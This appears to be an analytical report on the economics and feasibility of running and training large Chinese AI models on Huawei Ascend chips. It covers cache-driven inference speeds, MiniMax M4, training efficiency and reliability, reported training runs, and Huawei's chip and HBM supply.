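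**The effect of the cache.** Users waited a median of 277 milliseconds for the first token, and 90% of them waited less than 459. That is very quick for such long prompts, and it was possible because 97.2% of the input came from the cache. Phoenix Technology also gives a prefill speed of 929,600 tokens per second per chip "including cache hits". The chip doesn't process anything like that number. It processes 26,030 new tokens, which are 2.8% of the total:

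26,030 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 929,600

If only 90% of the input came from the cache, the same chip would process about 260,000 tokens per second. Most of the headline speed therefore comes from the workload and the storage system, and a lab with less repetitive traffic would not match it on any chip. Wallstreetcn reported that by October DeepSeek had set aside about 100 pebibytes (roughly 113 million gigabytes) for its cache, and that it kept agents' entries for three days and chatbots' entries for seven.

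The cache matters less for revenue than for speed, because DeepSeek charges 0.02 yuan per million cached input tokens and 1 yuan per million new ones. Of every million input tokens, 972,000 come from the cache. DeepSeek earns about 0.019 yuan from these and 0.028 yuan, or 59% of its input revenue, from the other 28,000.

### Is Ascend cheaper?

DeepSeek published revenue but not cost. The technology columnist 大G看科技 (2026) concludes in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* that Ascend is the cheaper choice if the chip's full cost, including power, is less than 37.1% of its competitor's.

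The only known rental prices for the Ascend 950DT and the B200 come from a second CFi digest, which is weak evidence because it reports DeepSeek's revenue as its cost. It lists a 950DT machine at 90,000 yuan a month and a B200 machine at 335,000, or about 15 and 57 yuan per chip per hour if each machine holds eight chips. At those rates, the 950DT would cost 27% as much as the B200 for 37% of the work, making its tokens about 28% cheaper.

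Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs half as much as a B300. At those purchase prices, however, if the B300 did no more work than DeepSeek's competitor chip, tokens from the Ascend would be about 35% more expensive, excluding power and interconnect costs. Z.ai's claim of equal cost is therefore believable for a company buying or renting in China, where Nvidia's chips sell at a large premium, but probably false for one that could buy both chips at normal prices.

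### MiniMax's M4

MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, released M4 on 3 December. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, uses 66 billion for each token and can handle a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). M4 is nearly as large as Kimi K3, so its speed is more relevant to Moonshot than the speed of DeepSeek's smaller model.

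In MiniMax's tests, M4 decoded 1,589 tokens per second per 950DT, with each user receiving 100 tokens per second. China Fund News's *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (2026) reported that MiniMax described this as about three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. The two chips ran different models, so the comparison does not show that the 950DT is faster than the GB300. Xinhua Daily Telegraph notes that the comparison used test data from SemiAnalysis.

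M4 ran on the slower chip, the 950DT. A GB300 reads memory twice as fast and does 4-bit arithmetic about 7.5 times as fast. With equally good software, M4 should therefore run 2 to 7.5 times as fast on a GB300, or about 6 to 22 times as fast as K3.1 runs on that chip. M4's speed advantage comes entirely from the design of the model and its serving software, which also make up for the slower chip.

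A model's design can matter this much because it determines how much data each chip has to read from memory. At 1,589 tokens per second, one chip serves about 16 users at once. If every step produces one token for each user, a step lasts 10 milliseconds, in which a 950DT can read 40 gigabytes. If MiniMax spreads M4 over 64 chips in 4-bit form, each chip holds about 21 gigabytes of parameters. It has to read nearly all of them at each step, because the thousand or so users on the 64 chips together need almost every expert. That leaves about 19 gigabytes for the caches of the chip's 16 users, or 1.2 gigabytes each. If each user needed more, fewer would fit in the batch.

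M4 needs less because all 68 of its attention layers are sparse, so they process only selected parts of the conversation. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the previous version of the method. A small first calculation scores blocks of 128 tokens, and the main calculation uses only the 16 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens. That is 0.2% of a million-token conversation but 26% of an 8,000-token one, so the method helps far less with short requests. M4's new version also reduces the cache per token to about a quarter of its previous size. In MiniMax's tests with 8-bit numbers, the new attention kernel was 4.48 times as fast in prefill and 8 times as fast in decode.

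MiniMax also moves older parts of the cache to solid-state drives and keeps an index and the most-used data in HBM. The software loads what it needs from the drives while the chip is calculating. *HiSparse* (2026) tested a similar idea without changing the hardware. Keeping less of the cache in the chip's memory raised throughput from 600 to 1,257 tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and from 1,511 to 4,308 counting decode alone. Individual steps were no faster, so the whole gain came from larger batches. This makes the technique especially valuable on chips with little memory.

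MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said on 6 December that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). He credited sparse attention and solid-state drives. The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, but better chips could have contributed very little of such a gain in so short a time.

### A rough estimate for Kimi

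M4's figures allow a rough estimate for Moonshot. If M4's 1,589 tokens per second is three times K3.1's throughput on a GB300, K3.1 produces about 530. On a 950DT it would be 2 to 7.5 times slower, at roughly 70 to 265 tokens per second, assuming equally good kernels, which Moonshot doesn't yet have. At the rent of 15 yuan ($2.30) an hour, that works out at:

$2.30 ÷ 0.95 million tokens an hour ≈ $2.40 per million tokens at best

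$2.30 ÷ 0.25 million tokens an hour ≈ $9.20 per million tokens at worst

Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 in July, so it might cover its decode costs even on fairly slow Ascend chips, though it would also have to pay for prefill and idle chips. The estimate is for users who receive 100 tokens per second, and slower answers would cost less to generate.

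## Can a frontier model be trained on Ascend?

Several developers have pretrained large language models on Ascend chips, but nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model was pretrained on them. When a run goes smoothly, a well-tuned Ascend cluster operates at about a third of its theoretical peak speed, which is respectable for any chip. It is less clear how much time large Ascend clusters lose to faults, or how well they would train a model like Kimi K3 at full size.

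### Why training is harder to move than inference

If a chip fails while a lab is serving a model, only the users of the copy running on that chip have to wait. In training, all the chips share one set of parameters, and none of them can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

A failure therefore stops the whole run, and the lab loses the work since it last saved its progress. Suppose each chip fails once in 50,000 hours, so a cluster of 10,000 has a failure every five hours. If the lab saves every hour and takes half an hour to restart, it loses about an hour of work and restart time per failure, and the cluster makes progress roughly 82% of the time. A cluster of 50,000 chips would have a failure every hour, and with the same routine it would make progress well under half the time. Saving every ten minutes and restarting in five would raise that to about 85%.

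Rounding errors can also harm training, and they are harder to notice. Many corrections are too small to change a 16-bit parameter, so labs apply them to a 32-bit copy of the parameters and do most of the arithmetic in a shorter format. With 8 or 4 bits, small errors in the same direction can build up over thousands of steps until the model suddenly gets worse. Serving also involves rounding, but an error in one user's answer does not change the parameters for the next user.

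A mixture-of-experts model adds traffic between chips. K3 sends each token to 16 experts in almost every one of its 93 layers, or nearly 1,500 transfers per token. The experts' results must then be sent back, and the backward pass repeats the transfers in both directions.

These difficulties apply most to pretraining. Supervised tuning on chosen examples uses the same synchronized steps but far less text, so a fault delays the run by hours rather than weeks.

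Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that suits Ascend best. Cunningham notes that most of its time now goes to generating answers rather than updating the model's parameters, and generating answers is ordinary inference on independent copies of the model. A lab could generate the answers on Ascend and keep its Nvidia chips for the updates. It would have to watch for numerical differences, because each update depends on the probability the model gave each token, and two makes of chip can compute slightly different probabilities.

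### Model FLOPs utilization

Engineers measure training efficiency by model FLOPs utilization (MFU), where FLOPs are floating-point operations. It is the useful arithmetic a cluster achieves divided by its theoretical maximum:

MFU = useful operations per second ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second)

Useful operations are those the model requires, usually estimated as six per active parameter per token. When chips are short of memory, training runs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them in the backward pass. This extra work keeps the chips busy but does not count as useful.

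As an illustration, take a model that uses 50 billion parameters on each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to an Ascend 950DT working at 8 bits, could do 10¹⁹ per second in theory. At 34% utilization they do 3.4 × 10¹⁸:

9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 31 days

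Interruptions come on top of this. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress between 40% and 75% of the time, after failures, restarts and communication delays. The same run would then take:

| Utilization | No interruptions | Progress 75% of the time | Progress 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 31 days | 41 days | 77 days |
| 20% | 52 days | 69 days | 130 days |
| 12% | 87 days | 116 days | 217 days |

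A cluster with poor software and frequent faults could take seven times as long as a good one with the same chips.

Utilization is a poor way to compare different makes of chip because their peak speeds differ. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300, or 18% including the slow period after each restart. At 21% of its 16-bit peak, a B300 performs about 470 trillion operations per second, nearly twice the roughly 265 trillion that a 910C performs at 34%.

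Teams also calculate utilization differently. The Beam figures leave out the central attention calculation, which was only about 2% of that model's arithmetic. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which tests AI-written training programs on Ascend, includes it. In a tiny model with 130 million parameters, that calculation made up 26.5% of the arithmetic, so including it raises the reported utilization by about a third without making training any faster.

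### Post-training DeepSeek V4 on the 910C

*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun et al., 2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, is the most detailed public account of training a very large model on Ascend. It describes how a group including Huawei adjusted every parameter of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4-Pro on 910Cs, the work that James covered in June.

The team began with an open-source recipe for Ascend, which reached 11.67% utilization. They recorded what the chips did during a training step and found that communication took 52% of the time:

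| Type of communication | Share of the chips' time |
|---|---|
| Adding up partial results and corrections | 25.2% |
| Passing results from one group of layers to the next | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.2% |

Traffic between experts was a small part of the problem, though it is the usual worry with this kind of model. Li and colleagues credit the SuperPoD's fast links for this. Much of the time in the second row was spent waiting, because some groups of layers had more work than others.

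Limited memory caused the largest slowdown. Each of the two processors in a 910C has 64 gigabytes, so the original recipe split individual matrices across four processors, which then had to add up their partial results repeatedly. The team split the attention layers' matrices across two processors instead. To make room, they moved the 32-bit parameters and the running averages of earlier corrections into the servers' ordinary memory. While a processor updates one portion, it fetches the next and sends back the previous one, so the slower memory causes little delay.

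Giving each processor several small groups of layers instead of one large group also shortened the waiting. A schedule built on DeepSeek's methods overlaps expert traffic with calculation, but it keeps two portions of the model on every processor. That schedule would not fit in memory because peak use had already reached 52 to 55 gigabytes.

The slowest kernel was the backward pass of DeepSeek's sparse attention. It took 17% of the calculation time but kept the chip's arithmetic circuits busy for less than a tenth of that. Neighbouring tokens nearly always select the same earlier parts of the text, but the kernel fetched those parts again for each token. AuraKernel, an AI agent the team built, rewrote the kernel to handle neighbouring tokens together, which made it about 1.2 times as fast. Merging chains of small operations sometimes produced larger speedups. One common function ran 8.9 times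 as fast after a single kernel replaced a long series of operations.

Together these changes raised utilization to 34.22%, or 2.93 times the starting figure. The training also raised V4-Pro's average score on operations research problems, such as scheduling and allocating resources, from 70.2% to 77.3%, and the model kept its general abilities.

This is strong evidence that Ascend can handle the calculations in a model of that size. It is much weaker evidence about endurance. The stability test that Li and colleagues describe used the smaller V4-Flash on 128 processors, probably 64 complete chips, and ran for 800 steps without an invalid result. Each step covered 128 sequences of at most 8,192 tokens:

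800 × 128 × 8,192 ≈ 840 million tokens

DeepSeek pretrained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many. The team had also done only supervised tuning and continued pretraining on specialist text, and left reinforcement learning for later.

### Who has pretrained on Chinese chips?

Z.ai's GLM-Image is a small case of pretraining on Ascend. Larger claims differ in how much their developers have disclosed:

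| Model | Developer | Work done on Chinese chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Huawei | Pretraining | About 6,000 Ascend processors |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (April 2026) | DeepSeek | "Part" of training, stage not stated | Ascend, number not known |
| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | Meituan | All training | More than 50,000, maker not named |
| Xing4.1-Preview (November 2026) | China Telecom | All training | 8,192 Ascend 910C |
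| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Pretraining | Neither maker nor number known |

**Pangu.** Huawei had the engineers and the motive to make Ascend training work first. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% utilization and performance comparable to DeepSeek R1, a leading open model at the time. Huawei chose the model's dimensions by simulating how different designs would run on its chips, so the result shows what Ascend can do with a model designed for it. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a smaller model that needed fewer memory-saving techniques and less communication between experts, and its utilization rose by 35% in relative terms.

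**Xing4.1-Preview** is the newest case and one of the clearest, because its developer names both the chip and the software. China Telecom trained the model from start to finish on 910Cs with MindSpore, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion on each token. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), which relays Huawei's account, gives the cluster size as 8,192 "NPUs" rather than 910Cs. If that means individual processors, of which each 910C has two, the cluster had only 4,096 910Cs.

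Chi and Xu report that China Telecom livestreamed the state of the training cluster for three days in late November. The company and Huawei adjusted the model to rely less on Ascend's relatively weak vector cores, which raised training speed by 15% to 30%. On SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, Xing4.1-Preview scored 96.2 on agent tasks, against 96.6 for the joint leaders, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All three are mid-sized models, so the score is little evidence about matching K3. China Telecom had earlier used Ascend to train a series of models, the largest with more than a trillion parameters.

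**LongCat-2.0.** Meituan, a food-delivery and local-services company, has made the most important claim because of its scale. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's official description, gives 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active on each token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of pretraining:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 50% more than the estimate for GLM-5. Meituan says the model never went wrong in a way that forced engineers to roll the run back to an earlier state.

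Meituan's chips are very likely Huawei Ascends and quite possibly 910Cs. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account, says that Meituan acknowledged HCCL, Huawei's communication library, and that its largest groups contained 48 machines. Huawei's 384-chip SuperPoD also has 48 servers, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Cunningham thinks the chips are probably 910Bs or something similar, because Meituan said each had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H800, and a 910C has 128. But Meituan may have counted a 910C's two 64-gigabyte processors separately. In that case, its 50,000 processors would be 25,000 complete chips, or about 65 SuperPoDs.

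Meituan says only that the run lasted more than a month. If 50,000 processors ran for 35 days, each averaged about 67 trillion useful operations per second, or 17% of the 16-bit peak of half a 910C. This rough estimate includes time lost to faults and is close to the 18% in *Beam Model Technical Report*.

Meituan took unusual care over silent errors, using deterministic kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order and so always give the same result for the same input. Engineers can then repeat a calculation, and any difference points to a faulty chip. *LongCat Flash Chat*, Meituan's description of an earlier model, gives this as a reason for the method. The company also reports more than 70% fewer failures but gives no starting figure, so readers can't tell how often the cluster stopped.

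**DeepSeek V4.** On the day DeepSeek released V4, Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training, as Baptista reported for Reuters. "Part" could mean pretraining, supervised tuning or a small experiment, and Quartz (2026) noted that the split between Huawei and Nvidia was unknown. Machine Heart's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* said that DeepSeek had trained V4 entirely on Chinese chips, which Huawei had not claimed. DeepSeek has released Ascend versions of its training tools, so it clearly takes training on Ascend seriously, but those tools came out five months after V4.

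### The sceptics' case

Sceptics accept that Ascend can train large models but doubt that it has trained the best ones. The South China Morning Post wrote in April that cutting-edge Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. Cunningham judged in the summer that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appeared to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Reports that Blackwell chips were used for K3 fit this view, as does Z.ai's silence about which chips it used to pretrain its flagships.

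LongCat's quality also supports the sceptics' case. In Meituan's own tests, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, slightly above GPT-5.5's 58.6 but well below Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2. Cunningham says it performed about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in independent tests, some way behind the leading models of the time.

That second argument is fairly weak. If the chips compute correctly, a model's quality depends mostly on its design, data and amount of training. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* points out that the LongCat team has existed only since 2023 and released its first model late last year. A team that new might have produced a similar model on Nvidia's chips. Chinese chips could still have hurt quality indirectly, by leaving the team less time for experiments or ruling out designs that ran badly on them.

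The labs' own choices are better evidence. DeepSeek has worked closely with Huawei, and Moonshot was short of chips for most of 2026, yet both apparently kept their hardest training on Nvidia. They must have thought Ascend was slower or riskier. But they could still rent Nvidia chips abroad at the time, so their choice doesn't show whether they could have managed without them. ByteDance says it has pretrained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips to prepare for larger runs, and 第一财经 reported in a 19 November headline that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own T-Head chips.

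Meituan's run is the best evidence against the claim that pretraining on this scale is impossible, but outsiders cannot verify it. Meituan has published neither the exact duration nor the failure rate. A company that wants to please Beijing has a reason to exaggerate, but a made-up training run of this size would be hard to keep secret. More likely, the run happened much as Meituan describes but took more effort than its summary suggests.

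### A model of 3 trillion parameters

Z.ai plans about 3 trillion parameters for GLM-5.5. Moonshot has not published a size for Kimi K4, but it will probably be at least as large as K3. Suppose such a model uses 100 billion parameters on each token, about as many as K3, and learns from 30 trillion tokens. Pretraining then takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost twice as many as LongCat-2.0. The table gives the time on 10,000 chips, first at T-Rex's utilization with no interruptions and then at the overall rate estimated for LongCat:

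| 10,000 chips | 34% of peak | 17% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C at 16 bits | 79 days | 157 days |
| Ascend 950DT at 8 bits | 59 days | 119 days |
| Nvidia B300 at 16 bits | 27 days | 54 days |

One of Z.ai's clusters of more than 10,000 chips could therefore finish such a run in three to five months if its chips were 910Cs on a single network, but nobody outside the company can confirm that they are. The training times for the 950DT assume stable training at 8-bit precision. DeepSeek trains at that precision on Nvidia chips, but there is no known report of a full 8-bit pretraining run on a 950DT.

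Cunningham is more cautious and estimates that a run the size of K3's would take 49 days on 50,000 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days, compared with about five days on the same number of GB300s. The central estimate corresponds to running the 950DTs at about a fifth of their 16-bit peak. Finishing in 90 days would take 27,000 chips.

The final run also accounts for a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, by Cunningham's estimate, because a lab first tests designs and data on smaller versions and later does the post-training. A mostly Chinese programme on K3's scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year.

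Those other jobs are easier to move to Ascend. Experiments on small models can run on separate clusters, and the Chinese chips that serve users can also generate answers for reinforcement learning. Each job that Z.ai or Moonshot moves frees more of its remaining Nvidia chips for pretraining.

GLM-5.5 is already late, so Z.ai has probably started pretraining it. A partly trained model can be moved to another make of chip, since its saved state is only a set of numbers, but small differences in rounding could make a stable run unstable. Ascend is a more realistic choice for GLM-5.5's reinforcement learning, or for pretraining its successor.

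Moonshot has more freedom with K4 if it has not begun the main run. But it has no known backward kernel for its attention method on Ascend, and Huawei has announced only a test of K3 with fewer layers. Moonshot also has access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba. If those were H800s on one network, they could finish the 3-trillion-parameter run in about 35 days at 30% utilization. If Moonshot can use enough of them at once, it has little reason to risk pretraining K4 on Ascend.

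## Can Huawei supply enough chips?

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, but its customers want more. Only about a fifth of those chips are 950DTs, the version meant for training, and companies much larger than Moonshot placed orders before it was planning to talk to Chinese chip makers. The main limit on 950DT production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

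### Dies, chips and computing power

Forecasts of Ascend production are easy to misread because some count chips and others count dies, and each 910C or 950 contains two dies.

The best-known forecast is a Bloomberg report from September 2025, carried in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies in total. They also expected 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies, which accounts for the total exactly:

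600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million dies

Huawei therefore planned for about 700,000 chips. By April 2026, the number was being used with a different meaning. TrendForce's *Decoding DeepSeek V4* (2026), citing EE Times China, gave Huawei's planned capacity as 1.6 million "units", more than twice the original plan.

Nobody has published a final count for 2026. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million finished chips, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. Epoch AI worked out its estimate from the memory available for each type:

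| Chip | Estimate for 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower than HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

If this is right, Huawei fell 170,000 short of its plan for the 910C but made far more of the new generation than Bloomberg's sources expected. The total is close to the misquoted 1.6 million only by coincidence.

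The estimate may be too high. Half of it is Huawei's own target for the 950PR, and in September Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said that there were still not many 950PRs on the market. According to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026), Xu also said that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still in testing and would not ship in volume until the end of the year or early 2027.

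Huawei's expected revenue also looks too low for 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that the company expected $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders it already had. That works out at $8,000 per chip, but by September a single 950DT card cost more than four times as much. Huawei may have sold most of its chips at older prices, kept many for its own cloud business, or received more orders since, or it may be shipping fewer than 1.5 million.

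The 910C figures are better supported. Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C SuperPoDs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Each SuperPoD has 384 chips, so the total is at least 384,000.

### Factory capacity and yield

SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, produces the 950's dies without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest way of printing circuits, because US-led export controls keep the machines out of China. It uses older machines whose light has a much longer wavelength, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

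A rough calculation shows how much of SMIC's capacity the 950 needs. A standard wafer has room for about 145 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% of them work, the rate used earlier as an illustration, then

145 × 0.35 ÷ 2 ≈ 25 chips per wafer

1,070,000 ÷ 25 ÷ 12 ≈ 3,600 wafers a month

for all the 950PRs and 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 950 would take up 6% of the 2026 capacity. Tom's Hardware gives a less generous picture, in which SMIC aims to reach 100,000 a month by growing fivefold in two years, so it started from about 20,000. The 950 would then need 18%, in competition with phone chips and other companies' AI chips. Even so, SMIC could make more Ascend dies if Huawei had memory to put beside them.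 Huawei is also adding two factories of its own.

For a lab that needs chips soon, SMIC's production time is a bigger problem than its capacity. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished chip, compared with three months for a similar chip at TSMC. A wafer that SMIC started on the day the remote-access rule took effect would yield working chips in July 2027.

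### High-bandwidth memory

To make HBM, a factory thins memory dies, drills vertical connections through them and stacks eight or more. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If 98% of layers work, about 85% of eight-layer stacks and 78% of twelve-layer stacks will work.

Huawei relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until 2026. The United States announced controls on HBM in early December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese companies had accumulated about 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026.

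Chinese factories are only starting to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Mujtaba reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had delayed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026. CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the memory that HBM is built from. In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory therefore looks optimistic for 2026, unless most of them arrive in the last weeks of the year.

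CXMT should produce much more in 2027. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 55,000 by the end of 2027. It allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished Ascend, and assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% to 70%. If CXMT's output rises steadily between those dates and its yield stays the same, Huawei will get about 3.4 times as much Chinese HBM in 2027:

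240,000 × 3.4 ≈ 800,000 chips

That assumes the 950DT has 96 gigabytes. With 144 gigabytes each, the same memory is enough for only about 540,000 chips. If Huawei also repeats its 750,000 950PRs, total production in 2027 will be between 1.3 and 1.6 million chips, hardly more than in 2026, because the foreign HBM for the 910C will be gone. But many more of the chips will be suitable for training. Better yields or more smuggling would raise the total.

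Huawei's own memory has made the most difference in the 950PR. That chip probably uses phone-type memory, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei got around the shortage by using slower memory in a chip for prefill. This suits a lab like Z.ai, which already runs prefill and decode on separate chips, but does little for a lab that wants to train models.

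Huawei also designed HiZQ, the 950DT's faster memory, but that does not give it the capacity to manufacture it. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei developed its memory with CXMT, while Downing notes that Huawei does not name the source of the HBM it ships. Huawei will present another HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A conference paper does not show when Huawei could produce that design in volume.

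### Packaging

Packaging joins the two dies and the memory into one chip. Bloomberg's sources said in 2025 that the difficulty of packaging was partly responsible for the shortage of 910Cs. A failure at this stage also wastes working parts. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910C packages succeed. At the same rate, Huawei would need enough HBM for 300,000 950DTs to make 240,000. Raising the rate to 90% would yield 30,000 more chips from the same memory.

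Packaging may become a tighter limit with the next generation. Huawei wants the Ascend 960 to be twice as fast as the 950, but SMIC will make it on the same process, so the extra speed must come mainly from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both use more of SMIC's wafers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters, but an earlier launch will not increase the supply of HBM.

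For now, HBM limits supply of the 950DT more than anything else. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington in 2025 trade talks to relax its controls on HBM but not those on lithography, which suggests that Chinese officials also saw HBM as the tighter limit. Xu did not single out any one part. He expected global supply of AI chips to meet demand around 2029, and perhaps later in China.

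### Is Nvidia's output 25 times Huawei's?

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, or four times as many as Huawei. Each is also much faster. Measured in H100s, Nvidia's production is equal to 23 million and Huawei's to 880,000:

23 million ÷ 0.88 million ≈ 26

The claim that Nvidia's output is more than 25 times Huawei's is almost certainly based on this. It circulated with the New York Times article on Huawei in late November, and Parekh repeats it without naming a source. *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026), an account of the same article, puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's and credits Epoch AI.

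The figure is sound as a measure of one year's production at the chips' advertised top speeds. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, Huawei reaches only 6%. Adding up the memory speed of all the chips, which matters more for decode, gives a gap of about 19 times. Counting only the Ascends with Chinese HBM gives a gap of almost 200 times.

None of these ratios shows whether a particular lab can get enough chips, since most of Nvidia's production was never going to China. If the 8,000-chip cluster that Moonshot looked for in Europe consisted of B300s, it would equal about 18,000 H100s, or 2% of Huawei's output for the year. Huawei could supply that if it gave Moonshot priority over other customers.

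### Who gets the chips?

Other companies are ahead of Moonshot in line for Huawei's chips. By April, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands of the new chips between them. DeepSeek's founder told investors he expected Huawei to deliver training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek was using 950DTs to serve customers by December, so it had received some, though not necessarily enough for a large training run. It is probably near the front of the line because it gives away Ascend software that makes Huawei's chips more useful to others.

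State telecom companies are also established customers. China Telecom has trained a series of models on Ascend, but no known report gives the size of its orders for the 950.

In 2025 Huawei also set aside about 100,000 910Cs for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects, a third of what Bloomberg's sources expected it to have available. On 30 November, despite the shortage in China, the cloud business began renting clusters of Ascend 950 chips to foreign customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Xu said that Chinese customers come first and that only very small numbers of chips go abroad, to buyers who can't get other chips or insist on a second supplier. Foreign customers can also use chips in China remotely, so the new service doesn't necessarily mean Huawei is exporting many.

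The largest demand may still be to come. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, expects six or seven Chinese labs to be training models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, each on a cluster of roughly 200,000 chips or more. Six such clusters would need about 1.2 million chips. Huawei's 2026 supply of 950DTs would fill one and a half clusters, and its 2027 supply would fill another three or four. Liao has an interest in describing demand as enormous, but about three labs on that scale would use all the 950DTs supplied through mid-2027.

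Huawei had sold out of the 910C in China by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026), and Xu said that the company was supplying as many chips as it could make. Huawei has not published waiting times. Beijing has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but its influence on supply is less clear, and no known report describes a formal system in which it allocates Ascend chips.

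Prices are the most direct evidence of the shortage. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The price rose because HBM had become more expensive. Epoch AI had assumed $20,000 for the card. Per dollar, a B300 bought for $40,000 offers about six times as much 4-bit arithmetic as a 950DT at the new price, and almost twice the memory speed. But few Chinese buyers can get a B300 for $40,000, so Huawei can charge much more than its chip would sell for in an open market.

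### The other Chinese chip makers

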